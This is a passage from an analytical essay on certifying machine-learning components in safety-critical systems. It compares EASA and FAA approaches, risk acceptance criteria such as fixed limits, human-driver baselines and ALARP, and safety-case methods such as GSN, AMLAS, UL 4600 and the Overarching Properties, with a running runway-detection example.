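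According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. These statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds. In this sense, which is much weaker than the one programmers are used to, a correct runway network can still misplace corners.

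The committee has repeatedly postponed publication. The target was the end of 2025 in an earlier version of EUROCAE's page for the group, June 2026 in the August 2025 slides, the third quarter of 2026 in the annual report, and 31 December 2026 in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's current page. The delay is partly due to the volume of comments, about 1,800 of which came from SAE's first ballot alone. The supporting information and worked use cases are not due until mid-2027, so the first developers may have to apply the standard without examples.

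EASA worried about this timetable because it wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking under the AI Act. It still referred to the draft in its November 2025 proposal. EASA will recognise the standard only if it serves both aircraft certification and air traffic management, covers the constituent from end to end, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

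The FAA has started from individual products. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, keeps existing rules and methods unless they are clearly inadequate. The FAA wants to begin with minor advisory functions and lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, and to learn from them before generalising. When a project raises a question that existing methods do not cover, the FAA and the applicant settle it for that case in an issue paper.

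The best-documented example is the cruise-level network from Collins Aerospace. The function recommends the best cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. Collins deliberately chose a modest function, at level D, so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

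Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and ODD, and how the company had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including its tools and parameter choices. The paper also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the criteria for the advisory function. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The assurance requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger piece of software.

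The three authors, one of whom (Darren Cofer) works for Collins, give neither accuracy figures nor details of the agreed method. They conclude that a developer can certify a neural network under existing processes. This seems right for level D, but the cruise-level network was probably an unusually easy case. The conventional algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any combination of inputs, so Collins could have generated as many training and test examples as it needed. No such algorithm exists for tasks such as interpreting a photograph of a runway at dusk.

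EASA's applicants know early what the authority expects, but they may face objectives that nobody knows how to meet in full. An FAA applicant can get a workable answer for one product, but that answer may be of little use to the next applicant. For example, a method for choosing altitudes may not help a company that wants to interpret camera images. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that manufacturers will have to certify the same component twice, and they want both authorities to adopt the joint standard.

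### Does a good process make a safe product?

A developer could complete every objective and still deliver a network that misreads runways if the experts who reviewed the ODD overlooked the same thing as its authors. The FAA has a related concern that the draft standard emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the product too little. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn them into requirements and to provide evidence for each from the deployed system.

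| FAA characteristic | What it would mean for the runway network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely its corners match the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | What it does inside the ODD, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How large its errors are, statistically, in use |
| Level of confidence | How good its calculated position is, as a statistical estimate |
| Sensitivity | How far the corners move when the image changes slightly |
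| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

The objection would be hard to test by comparing how often software from different assurance levels fails in service. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic in systems that run level A software, so this software usually has more backup than level D software, and a better record might come from the backup. The failures of most interest should also be so rare that even a large fleet would experience few of them.

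The experience behind the assurance levels also comes from hand-written code, where developers can use traceability and structural coverage. The good record of conventional software therefore supports learning assurance only indirectly. Learned components have hardly any record of their own yet, as Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals only by the end of 2025.

Supporters of the process view can reasonably reply that the process includes measurements of the product. LM-04 requires a number for the trained model, and the developers must also test the converted version. EASA also prefers checking the frozen model to trusting the training tools, which is close to what the FAA is asking for. The FAA's characteristics, in turn, depend on the process. If the labels are wrong, high precision means the network has learned to repeat the mistakes. If the team chose its network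 using the test set, its estimate of the expected error will be too low. An assessor therefore cannot interpret the product evidence without knowing how the developers handled the data, and Collins included this information in its white paper.

The objection is therefore valid against a process that consists only of plans and reviews, but neither EASA nor the committee proposes one. It is a stronger objection to making a process the whole of the top-level objective. An applicant could meet LM-04 with a well-supported bound of 5 errors in 10,000 images, or with an equally well-supported bound of 5 in 100. Learning assurance gives reason to believe the figure, but the developer still needs a separate statement of acceptable risk to judge whether it is low enough.

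## Objectives that say how much risk is acceptable

A developer can define acceptable risk by a fixed limit, by a comparison with people or older equipment, or by a duty to keep reducing the risk until someone judges the remaining risk acceptable. Aviation uses fixed limits, such as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions. Cars and medical devices have no equivalent scale, so their manufacturers have to derive a figure or defend a judgement for each product.

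### A fixed limit

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles – Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm caused by cars in which nothing is broken. Learned components can cause such harm. For example, a neural network that processes camera images might mistake the shadow of a bridge for a stopped lorry and make the car brake hard on an open motorway. The standard's goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Its companion standard on electronic failures, ISO 26262, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", a definition that engineers cannot test a car against.

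Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer therefore defines an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion specifies what the absence of unreasonable risk means for the function, for instance as a maximum number of harmful events per hour. The validation target is the value that testing has to reach to support the claim that the car meets the criterion. The standard does not fix either number, but it mentions several principles for deriving them.

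One of these principles, minimum endogenous mortality, comes from European railway engineering. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15, which the railway engineers put at 2 in 10,000 per year. A new technical system should not noticeably raise this rate, which they took to mean an increase of no more than a twentieth, or 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

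To turn this into a figure for a car, suppose that a person spends 500 hours a year in it. The limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. If the manufacturer reserves a tenth of this for needless emergency braking, the acceptance criterion A is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Most needless braking hurts nobody, so the permitted rate of braking, R, can be much higher:

A = R × P(a car is close behind) × P(its driver cannot avoid a collision) × P(the collision kills the person in front).

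With invented values of 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 500, R is 10⁻⁴, or one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours of driving. The validation target would be at least 10,000 hours without such a stop, and several times that for reasonable confidence.

This is the best case for a fixed limit. It turns a phrase about moral concepts into an event that a test team can count, and an authority that dislikes the result can identify the factor it disputes. The limit also doesn't depend on how well humans drive, so a poor system cannot pass just because human drivers are worse.

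The main difficulty is that the answer depends on choices and estimates that nobody can fully justify. The twentieth and the tenth have no deep justification, and neither did aviation's figure of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. If each of the three probabilities is too favourable by a factor of three, the permitted rate is 27 times too high. The probabilities also have to describe traffic at the moments when the network errs, which may differ from average traffic. If bridge shadows mislead the network mostly on busy motorways, a car might be close behind in half the cases instead of a tenth, and the permitted rate would fall to one stop in 50,000 hours. The manufacturer would therefore need to know a lot about the network's mistakes to decide how many are acceptable.

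### Safer than what?

Defining acceptable risk by comparison avoids the need to justify an absolute number. In the safety assessment chapter of its 2024 guidance, EASA expects AI-based systems to be at least as safe as traditional systems developed with existing methods. EASA's September 2026 conference paper adds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

This is easy to apply when a network replaces an existing system. At a large airport, the equivalent of the camera-based landing aid is a radio landing system with a long record, and the network would have to match it. A small airfield may have no such system, so the network would be compared with a pilot looking out of the window. The same network could fail the first comparison and pass the second. EASA notes that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Such applications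 have no equivalent traditional system, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on a substitute for the comparison.

Road regulators mostly compare the machine with a human driver. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane and control its speed without the driver's input. Such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable collision that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. In the regulation's guidance on critical scenarios, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g.

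A driver with these reactions needs about 42 metres to stop from 60 km/h. Suppose the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary car. If the car is 50 metres away, the modelled driver could stop in time, so the automated system must avoid the collision. If it is 30 metres away, braking alone would not be enough, and a collision does not count against the system in the same way. A test team can check this on a track in an afternoon.

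However, the comparison covers only the scenarios in the guidance, in which another vehicle cuts in, pulls out or brakes hard. These scenarios test reaction time, where a computer has a natural advantage. A learned component is more likely to do badly at tasks people find easy, such as recognising a lorry lying on its side. A driver model that consists of reaction times does not reveal this weakness. The general ban on preventable collisions still covers it, but the manufacturer has to think of the scenario first.

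UN negotiators kept the careful driver as a reference in their draft regulation on automated driving systems, which covers more than lane keeping on motorways. They scheduled the vote for June 2026.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without these vehicles. Meeting one aim doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Automated cars that drive as safely as careful people could still make the roads more dangerous overall if they attracted passengers away from buses or led to many extra journeys. Cars slightly less safe than a careful driver would fail the first test, but they could prevent deaths if they mainly replaced drunk drivers.

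In Germany, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry proposed a more lenient comparison in 2017. It considered automated driving justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". Engineers now usually say "positive risk balance". This standard is easier to meet than a comparison with a careful driver, because human driving as a whole includes driving by people who are tired, drunk or distracted.

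The table below shows how much depends on this choice. All the figures are invented, including the automated car's rate of 50 injury crashes per 100 million kilometres.

| Baseline | Crashes per 100 million km | The automated car is |
|---|---|---|
| All human driving | 100 | Twice as safe |
| Sober, attentive drivers | 60 | Slightly safer |
| Sober, attentive drivers in new cars with automatic emergency braking | 45 | Slightly less safe |
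| The same drivers and cars, only on the motorways where the system works | 20 | Much less safe |

Each row has some merit. People who favour the first can argue that the system would replace the drivers on the road today, and that every year of delay means more deaths. But a careful driver whose new car already brakes automatically in an emergency would take on slightly more risk by switching, and would probably want to know. The last row seems the fairest for a decision about a specific system, because it compares like with like. It is also the hardest to fill in, since crash records rarely show how attentive the driver was. The baseline also changes as ordinary cars improve, so a system approved this year might fail the same comparison in ten years.

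### An average can improve while one group loses

Suppose 100 people die on a road network each year, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. After automation, 40 die in cars and 30 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, which is a clearly positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half. The pedestrians bear the extra risk, although they did not buy the cars and get none of the protection.

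Learned components make this more likely because their errors are uneven. A pedestrian detector trained on few images of wheelchair users may miss them more often than other pedestrians. If wheelchair users make up 1 in 500 encounters and the detector misses them ten times as often, the overall miss rate rises by less than 2%, which an assessor who looked only at that rate would hardly notice.

The German commission seems to have seen the problem. Its rules on unavoidable accidents allow programming that reduces the number of injuries in general, but forbid those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. The commission also presented the positive balance as a minimum condition for approval. A developer can address the problem more directly by making the comparison separately for each group, so that no group ends up worse off. This takes more evidence,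 because a small group has few crashes to count, and it may block a system that would save many lives overall. Whether such a trade is acceptable is a moral question, and engineers should not settle it by choosing which average to report.

### Reduce the risk in a fixed order, then judge what is left

Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk rather than starting from a number in the standard or from a comparison. It identifies the hazards and then reduces the risks in a fixed order, first through safer design, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings and training.

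A hospital might use a network to read chest X-rays and move urgent cases to the front of the queue. One hazard is that the network overlooks a collapsed lung and the patient waits for hours. The manufacturer could improve the design by training the network on more images of small collapses. As a protective measure, it could ensure that a radiologist sees every image within two hours, whatever the network's ranking. Finally, it could warn users that the network is less reliable on images from portable machines. Warnings come last because they work only if a busy person remembers them.

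The manufacturer then judges each remaining risk, and afterwards all of them together. If a risk still exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefit outweighs the risk. EU medical device law is stricter in that it expects manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. That condition matters for the X-ray network because its developers could make it overlook very few collapsed lungs by having it flag almost every image as urgent, but the queue would then be useless.

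Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act contains nearly the same sequence for high-risk AI systems. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", apply controls to those it cannot eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider chooses beforehand. Providers must consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups, which partly addresses the problem of averages, but the Act sets no limit on the added risk to any group.

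Article 9's fixed order would close a gap in EASA's SRM-01 and SRM-02, which do not require the applicant to improve the network before adding a protective layer. Under Article 9, a provider could not leave a network unimproved when it could be made better and rely on a monitor instead. But "technically feasible" is demanding if taken literally. Developers can nearly always collect another 100,000 images, so it is unclear when they may stop.

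British law uses an older test that takes cost into account. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts had already interpreted similar words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) to mean that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

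An example shows the effect of "grossly". A factory robot uses a camera network to stop when a worker comes near, and the worker's risk of death is 1 in 2,000 per year. A light curtain, which stops the robot when somebody breaks a beam, would cut this to 1 in 20,000. It costs £20,000 and lasts ten years, during which it would prevent 0.0045 deaths on average, worth £9,000 at £2 million per death. The curtain would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the employer should probably still install it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

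The Health and Safety Executive, the UK regulator, combines this duty with two risk thresholds. Its guidance suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year is intolerable for workers in almost any circumstances, while one below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. ALARP matters most between these thresholds.

A duty to reduce risk has the advantage that meeting a target does not end the work. A manufacturer that only has to meet a set figure, or beat human drivers, can ignore cheap improvements once it has done so. The weakness is that somebody has to judge how much each measure would help. This is fairly easy for a light curtain, but nobody can say in advance how many dangerous errors another 100,000 training images would remove, so the calculation has no reliable input. An employee of the company selling the product often makes the final judgement, although an outside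 body may review it.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk category includes AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, and AI for listed uses that can significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights.

EU lawmakers postponed both sets of rules in 2026. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, the rules for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, employment and border control now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into products, such as robotics and industrial machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

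The Act as adopted in 2024 applies its requirements directly to one group of products, which then included medical devices, lifts and toys. Aircraft and cars come under the requirements only through the rules for their own sectors. Article 9 will therefore not bind an aircraft manufacturer directly in August 2028, and Article 9(5) will apply to the runway network in whatever form EASA's rulemaking gives it.

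### Credit for a safety benefit

Every approach so far limits how much harm a system may do. An aircraft designer can also consider how much harm the system would prevent, and whether a large benefit should make approval easier. mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's guidance would allow this under the name "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one, but not for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a defined floor. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention the idea, so for now the evidence that it would apply to AI is mefby's essay.

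The idea itself is certainly EASA's. *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), a non-binding EASA certification memorandum, introduced such a credit for small aircraft and does not mention AI. EASA had found that most European helicopter accidents over ten years involved small helicopters, and that automatic stabilisation or a better picture of the situation would have helped the pilots. Such equipment existed, but EASA recognised that the cost of showing compliance often kept it out of the aircraft. The usual hazard assessment covers what happens when the equipment fails but not the accidents it prevents.

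The credit applies only to single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters below certain certification categories, and the equipment must address a safety concern that EASA has already identified in its annual review or its European safety plan. The applicant carries out the normal hazard assessment. The severity of each failure condition and its permitted probability stay the same, and only the assurance level may drop, for example from B to C. EASA rules out level D for catastrophic failure conditions and may impose further requirements where level D would cover hazardous ones. It also warns against counting the credit twice, because a lower level can allow easier verification methods.

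Another condition, especially relevant to the landing aid, is that the new equipment must not change what the aircraft is allowed to do, such as moving from flight by sight to flight by instruments. Under a similar rule for AI, a camera system that gives an extra check to pilots who can see the runway might qualify, but one that lets them land in lower cloud would not. This seems right, since pilots would otherwise offset the safety benefit by flying in worse weather.

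The argument for the credit is that more owners may install a cheaper device. In a hypothetical example, a warning system could affect 100 accidents over ten years. If every aircraft had the fully assured version, it would prevent 50 accidents and its own errors would cause 1. But it is expensive, so only a tenth of owners install it, for a net gain of 4.9 accidents prevented. A version developed to a lower level might cause ten times as many accidents if every aircraft had it. If half of owners install it, it prevents 25 accidents and causes 5, for a net gain of 20. The strict requirement would then prevent about 15 fewer accidents.

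The result holds until the cheaper version is about 40 times as dangerous as the expensive one. Nobody can say whether one assurance level changes the danger by a factor of 2 or 200, because the levels do not correspond to failure rates. The benefit is also uncertain. EASA describes its assessments of the benefit as "qualitative and hence somewhat subjective in nature", which is why it gave the decision to a board.

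Another objection is that, for a learned component, a lower level would let the applicant use a claimed benefit to relax the work that supports the claim. The benefit of the runway network depends on how rarely it misplaces the runway. Most of the evidence for this comes from learning assurance, and a lower level would mean less of that evidence, or weaker evidence. Data from service could help. mefby mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs and collects data in real use, presumably without anyone acting on its output. Such trials could show how often the network is right, but not how pilots behave once they trust it.

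The credit might also weaken EASA's refusal to accept learned components at levels A and B. If the board lowered the level first, a network that needed level B could be accepted at level C. mefby does not specify which rule would take precedence. The FAA's roadmap avoids this conflict. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects AI to meet strong assurance criteria and preferably also improve safety, so the safety benefit would not replace any of the assurance.

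A one-level credit looks reasonable for a system that only adds a warning or a second opinion, where the pilot can carry on as before if it fails. It is much harder to defend for a network whose undetected errors could cause an accident by themselves. The hazard assessment has already shown that people depend on that network's output, and a benefit to the average flight does little to protect passengers on a flight where the output is wrong.

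## Objectives argued in a safety case

The developers of the runway network must explain why tests on a collection of photographs justify trusting the network on next winter's approaches, even if they have a well-supported error bound and a risk target to compare it with. They write this explanation down in a safety case. The top-level objective is a claim about one system in one setting, and the developers argue for it from evidence. The same network would need separate cases for daytime use and for landings in low cloud.

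Standards for cars, railway electronics and radioactive waste management already recommend safety cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

### Writing the argument down

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A goal is a claim, and a strategy describes how lower goals support a higher one. A solution refers to evidence, such as a test report. Context states where a claim applies and defines its terms. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice.

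A small argument for the landing aid, reusing the invented error rates from the discussion of SRM-02, might run as follows:

- Goal 1: The landing aid is acceptably safe for pilots who can see the runway.
- Context for Goal 1: Daylight, the paved runways in the ODD, and distances from 3 kilometres down to the threshold. "Acceptably safe" means that the aid meets the probability objectives from the hazard assessment.
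- Strategy for Goal 1: Deal with each failure condition in turn.
- Assumption behind the strategy: The hazard assessment found every failure condition to which the network could contribute.
- Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: If the guidance disappears, the pilot can continue by eye or break off the approach. Evidence: simulator sessions with pilots.
- Goal 3, supporting Goal 1: The display shows dangerously wrong guidance no more than once in 100,000 flight hours.
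- Goal 4, supporting Goal 3: The network makes a dangerous error no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. Evidence: tests on approaches that the developers never saw.
- Goal 5, supporting Goal 3: The monitor misses no more than 1 in 100 of these errors. Evidence: tests in which engineers shifted the corners on purpose.

The link from Goals 4 and 5 to Goal 3 is itself a claim that meeting both is enough to meet Goal 3. The arithmetic is correct, but a reviewer could object that deliberately shifted corners are easier to detect than the network's own mistakes. The reviewer could also challenge the assumption, because guidance that flickers on and off near the ground might distract a pilot more than guidance that disappears, and neither Goal 2 nor Goal 3 covers flickering.

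The Working Group stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram helps people find the step they disagree about. Under a process standard, a committee has already decided that the listed activities are enough, so applicants do not have to repeat its reasoning. This saves a lot of work when a product resembles earlier ones. Applicants have much less earlier reasoning to rely on for a neural network, so writing the argument out makes more sense. The drawback is that the authority needs people who can judge a new argument for every product.

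### AMLAS: building the case in six stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives developers a template for arguing that a neural network is safe. The process it describes runs alongside development, and each stage ends with a written part of the safety case. The method mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples before use.

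| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | A model that meets these requirements also meets the component's |
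| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log; results of checking the data | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of decisions; internal test results | The developers built the model in a sufficient way |
| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Verification results and a log | The model meets each requirement |
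| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements and descriptions; operating scenarios | A log of expected errors; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the working system |

The system requirements that enter stage 1 must already include a limit on acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues leave this limit to domain experts or regulators, so a safety case depends on a risk target or comparable standard set outside it. The engineers then decide how much each part of the system must contribute to meeting the limit. If a conventional receiver would catch some errors, the network's share can be smaller. This division is an assumption in the argument for the network, and the engineers have to defend it in the safety case for the whole landing aid.

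In stage 2, they turn the network's share into measurable properties, including how well it copes with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. The measures have to reflect harm. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, but an accuracy score counts each as one error. Experts then judge, by review or simulation, whether a model with these properties would make the system safe.

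The data requirements in stage 3 cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. An explicit requirement for balance would have exposed the imbalance. The team assembles separate images for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification images look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep those images from the developers. The claim about the data is only that they make a satisfactory model possible, because even good data cannot guarantee one.

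During stage 4, the developers train several candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and record why they chose one. Verification in stage 5 can use tests, mathematical proof or both. A proof may establish the wrong property, even though it sounds stronger than testing. For example, engineers might prove that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but a pilot could learn little from this about how the network performs in rain.

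By stage 6, the engineers know many of the errors the model will still make, and they design the system to tolerate them. For instance, a runway cannot jump sideways between two video frames, so the landing aid could ignore a single frame in which it appears to jump. The engineers also have to monitor whether their assumptions about the surroundings still hold once the system is in service.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-braking system and reports that completing the method yields 34 items of safety evidence. The verification results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements, while the records of data and training give reasons to trust those results. This division seems a sensible way to settle the dispute between supporters of process and product evidence. The word "sufficient" in stages 3 and 4 is the weak point because, like "acceptable"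 in EASA's SRM-01, it has no threshold. A developer could therefore fill in every template with poor reasons.

### UL 4600: listing what the case must address

AMLAS guides a developer through the work on one component. UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) from the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), covers whole products that operate without human supervision, chiefly self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case built on claims and gives long lists of prompts about what the case should address.

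UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* covers hazards, sensors and object tracking, along with subjects that have little to do with the learned components. The second edition (2022), for example, added a requirement that occupants can get out safely whenever they ask to. A team focused on its network's error rates could easily overlook this requirement, and it would not appear in a blank GSN diagram. Philip Koopman, who worked with UL on the standard, describes it as a set of "requirements and safety lessons learned".

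Developers may wrongly treat the prompts as a form to fill in. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and the lists as non-exhaustive, so developers who have answered every prompt still have to consider what is special about their own vehicle.

UL added autonomous lorries to the third edition of UL 4600 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines the standard with ISO 5083, a newer international standard for automated driving, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for highly automated cars.

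### Three properties in place of a long list

Some aviation specialists have tried to shorten the list of objectives. In December 2015, the FAA invited experts to a workshop to generalise the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems, and they arrived at three "Overarching Properties". A product that has all three should deserve approval. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), written for NASA, explains the properties.

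| Property | What must be true | What this would mean for the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written definition of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people need from it, including safety | The ODD, the permitted corner error and the response to unfamiliar images are the right ones |
| Correctness | The product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions | The installed network stays within the permitted error, including on a dirty lens or in low sun |
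| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety | Nothing else that the network has learned can endanger the aircraft |

The group first called these properties "meta-objectives". Holloway explains that the group dropped the name because the properties are nothing like the objectives in software standards, each of which is one item among many. The properties describe the finished product and do not prescribe how the applicant demonstrates them.

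Intent is difficult to argue for a learned component because training images take the place of detailed requirements. The applicant would have to argue that the images and the written requirements together capture what a runway looks like. Correctness is demanding because "foreseeable" covers all known abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. If pilots will predictably leave the aid on in light rain, excluding rain from the ODD would probably not satisfy this objective.

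Innocuity looks hardest to show, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements and identify the ones that would also make it mark a canal. An applicant would probably have to argue about the network's behaviour instead, for example by showing that a monitor blocks its output on unfamiliar scenes.

The properties reduce process work less than their brevity suggests. Holloway imagines an infallible oracle who can say whether a product has them. An authority that could consult this oracle would not need to know how the product was built. No such oracle exists, so authorities still need to know. Developers must define a process and follow it, and their evidence for Intent must be as rigorous as the assurance level requires. Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient.

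The group spent much of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies revealed deficiencies in the criteria. The group then turned to explicit arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to these arguments. The three properties therefore became the top claims of an argument very similar to a safety case.

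Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists five trials on learned components. One, from 2025, concerns camera-based runway guidance and includes arguments about the quality of the training data, performance measures and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In another, on a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery, the researchers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were.

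The battery result is useful because it shows where the gap is. A similar result would not be enough for the landing aid, where the main danger is an error in the function the pilot wants. Daw and Holloway conclude that projects are using the properties successfully, but Holloway helped create the properties. The trials mostly show that engineers can organise an argument around them, not that an authority should accept the argument.

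### The Nimrod and the search for support

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence to the contrary. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Shortly afterwards, on 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

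In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that this safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. According to the passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the main reason was that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the case became a paperwork exercise, and they lost the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

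In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave later described a culture of "paper safety", with long documents, routine outsourcing and too little input from operators. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority.

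The Nimrod alone is weak evidence against safety cases in general. People who already believe an aircraft is safe could tick off a list of process objectives just as carelessly, and Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more general criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached, as one of her main objections. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

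The bias can easily affect arguments about learned components, because a team can choose among dozens of error measures, data sets and thresholds. It could report an average corner error of 2 pixels and omit the one evening approach on which the network marked a river instead of the runway.

Some engineers doubt that safety cases are especially vulnerable to this problem. Ladkin (2014), writing on a mailing list for safety specialists, asked why it doesn't also affect civil aviation's DERs, engineers whom the FAA authorises to approve designs on its behalf. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post in the same debate, describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both regimes. These are personal observations, but the comparison is fair, because every manufacturer wants approval. A process list still has one advantage, because it fixes the questions an applicant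 must answer, whereas a safety case lets the applicant choose an argument that avoids a weak spot.

### Writing down the doubts

Defenders of safety cases largely accept that bias is a risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on such cases, call it a credible criticism. One remedy is to make authors record and answer each reason their claim might be false. The 2021 version of GSN includes symbols for such challenges, and the Working Group recommends this style of debate for evaluating arguments.

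John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University based a method called eliminative argumentation on this idea. Whoever writes the safety case lists possible "defeaters", and confidence grows as evidence rules them out. A defeater can be a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence, or the step between them. For the landing aid, possible defeaters are that the network could mark a taxiway in low sun, that the test images might come from the same flights as the training images, or that the monitor and the network might fail together because they share a camera. The last doubt would undermine the step from Goals 4 and 5 to Goal 3 even if Goals 4 and 5 were both true.

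Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to record and resolve defeaters, and to judge whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Authors must also test the evidence by considering how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that a good network makes a dangerous error in 1 approach out of 10,000 and a poor one in 1 out of 100, and that errors on different approaches are independent. The chance of 50 approaches without an error is 99.5% for the good network and 61% for the poor one, so even the poor network would probably produce this result. For 500 approaches, the chances are 95% and 0.7%, so an error-free result is much stronger evidence that the network is good. An author who only looks for support could cite either result, but comparing the chances for both networks shows that the smaller result is weak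 evidence.

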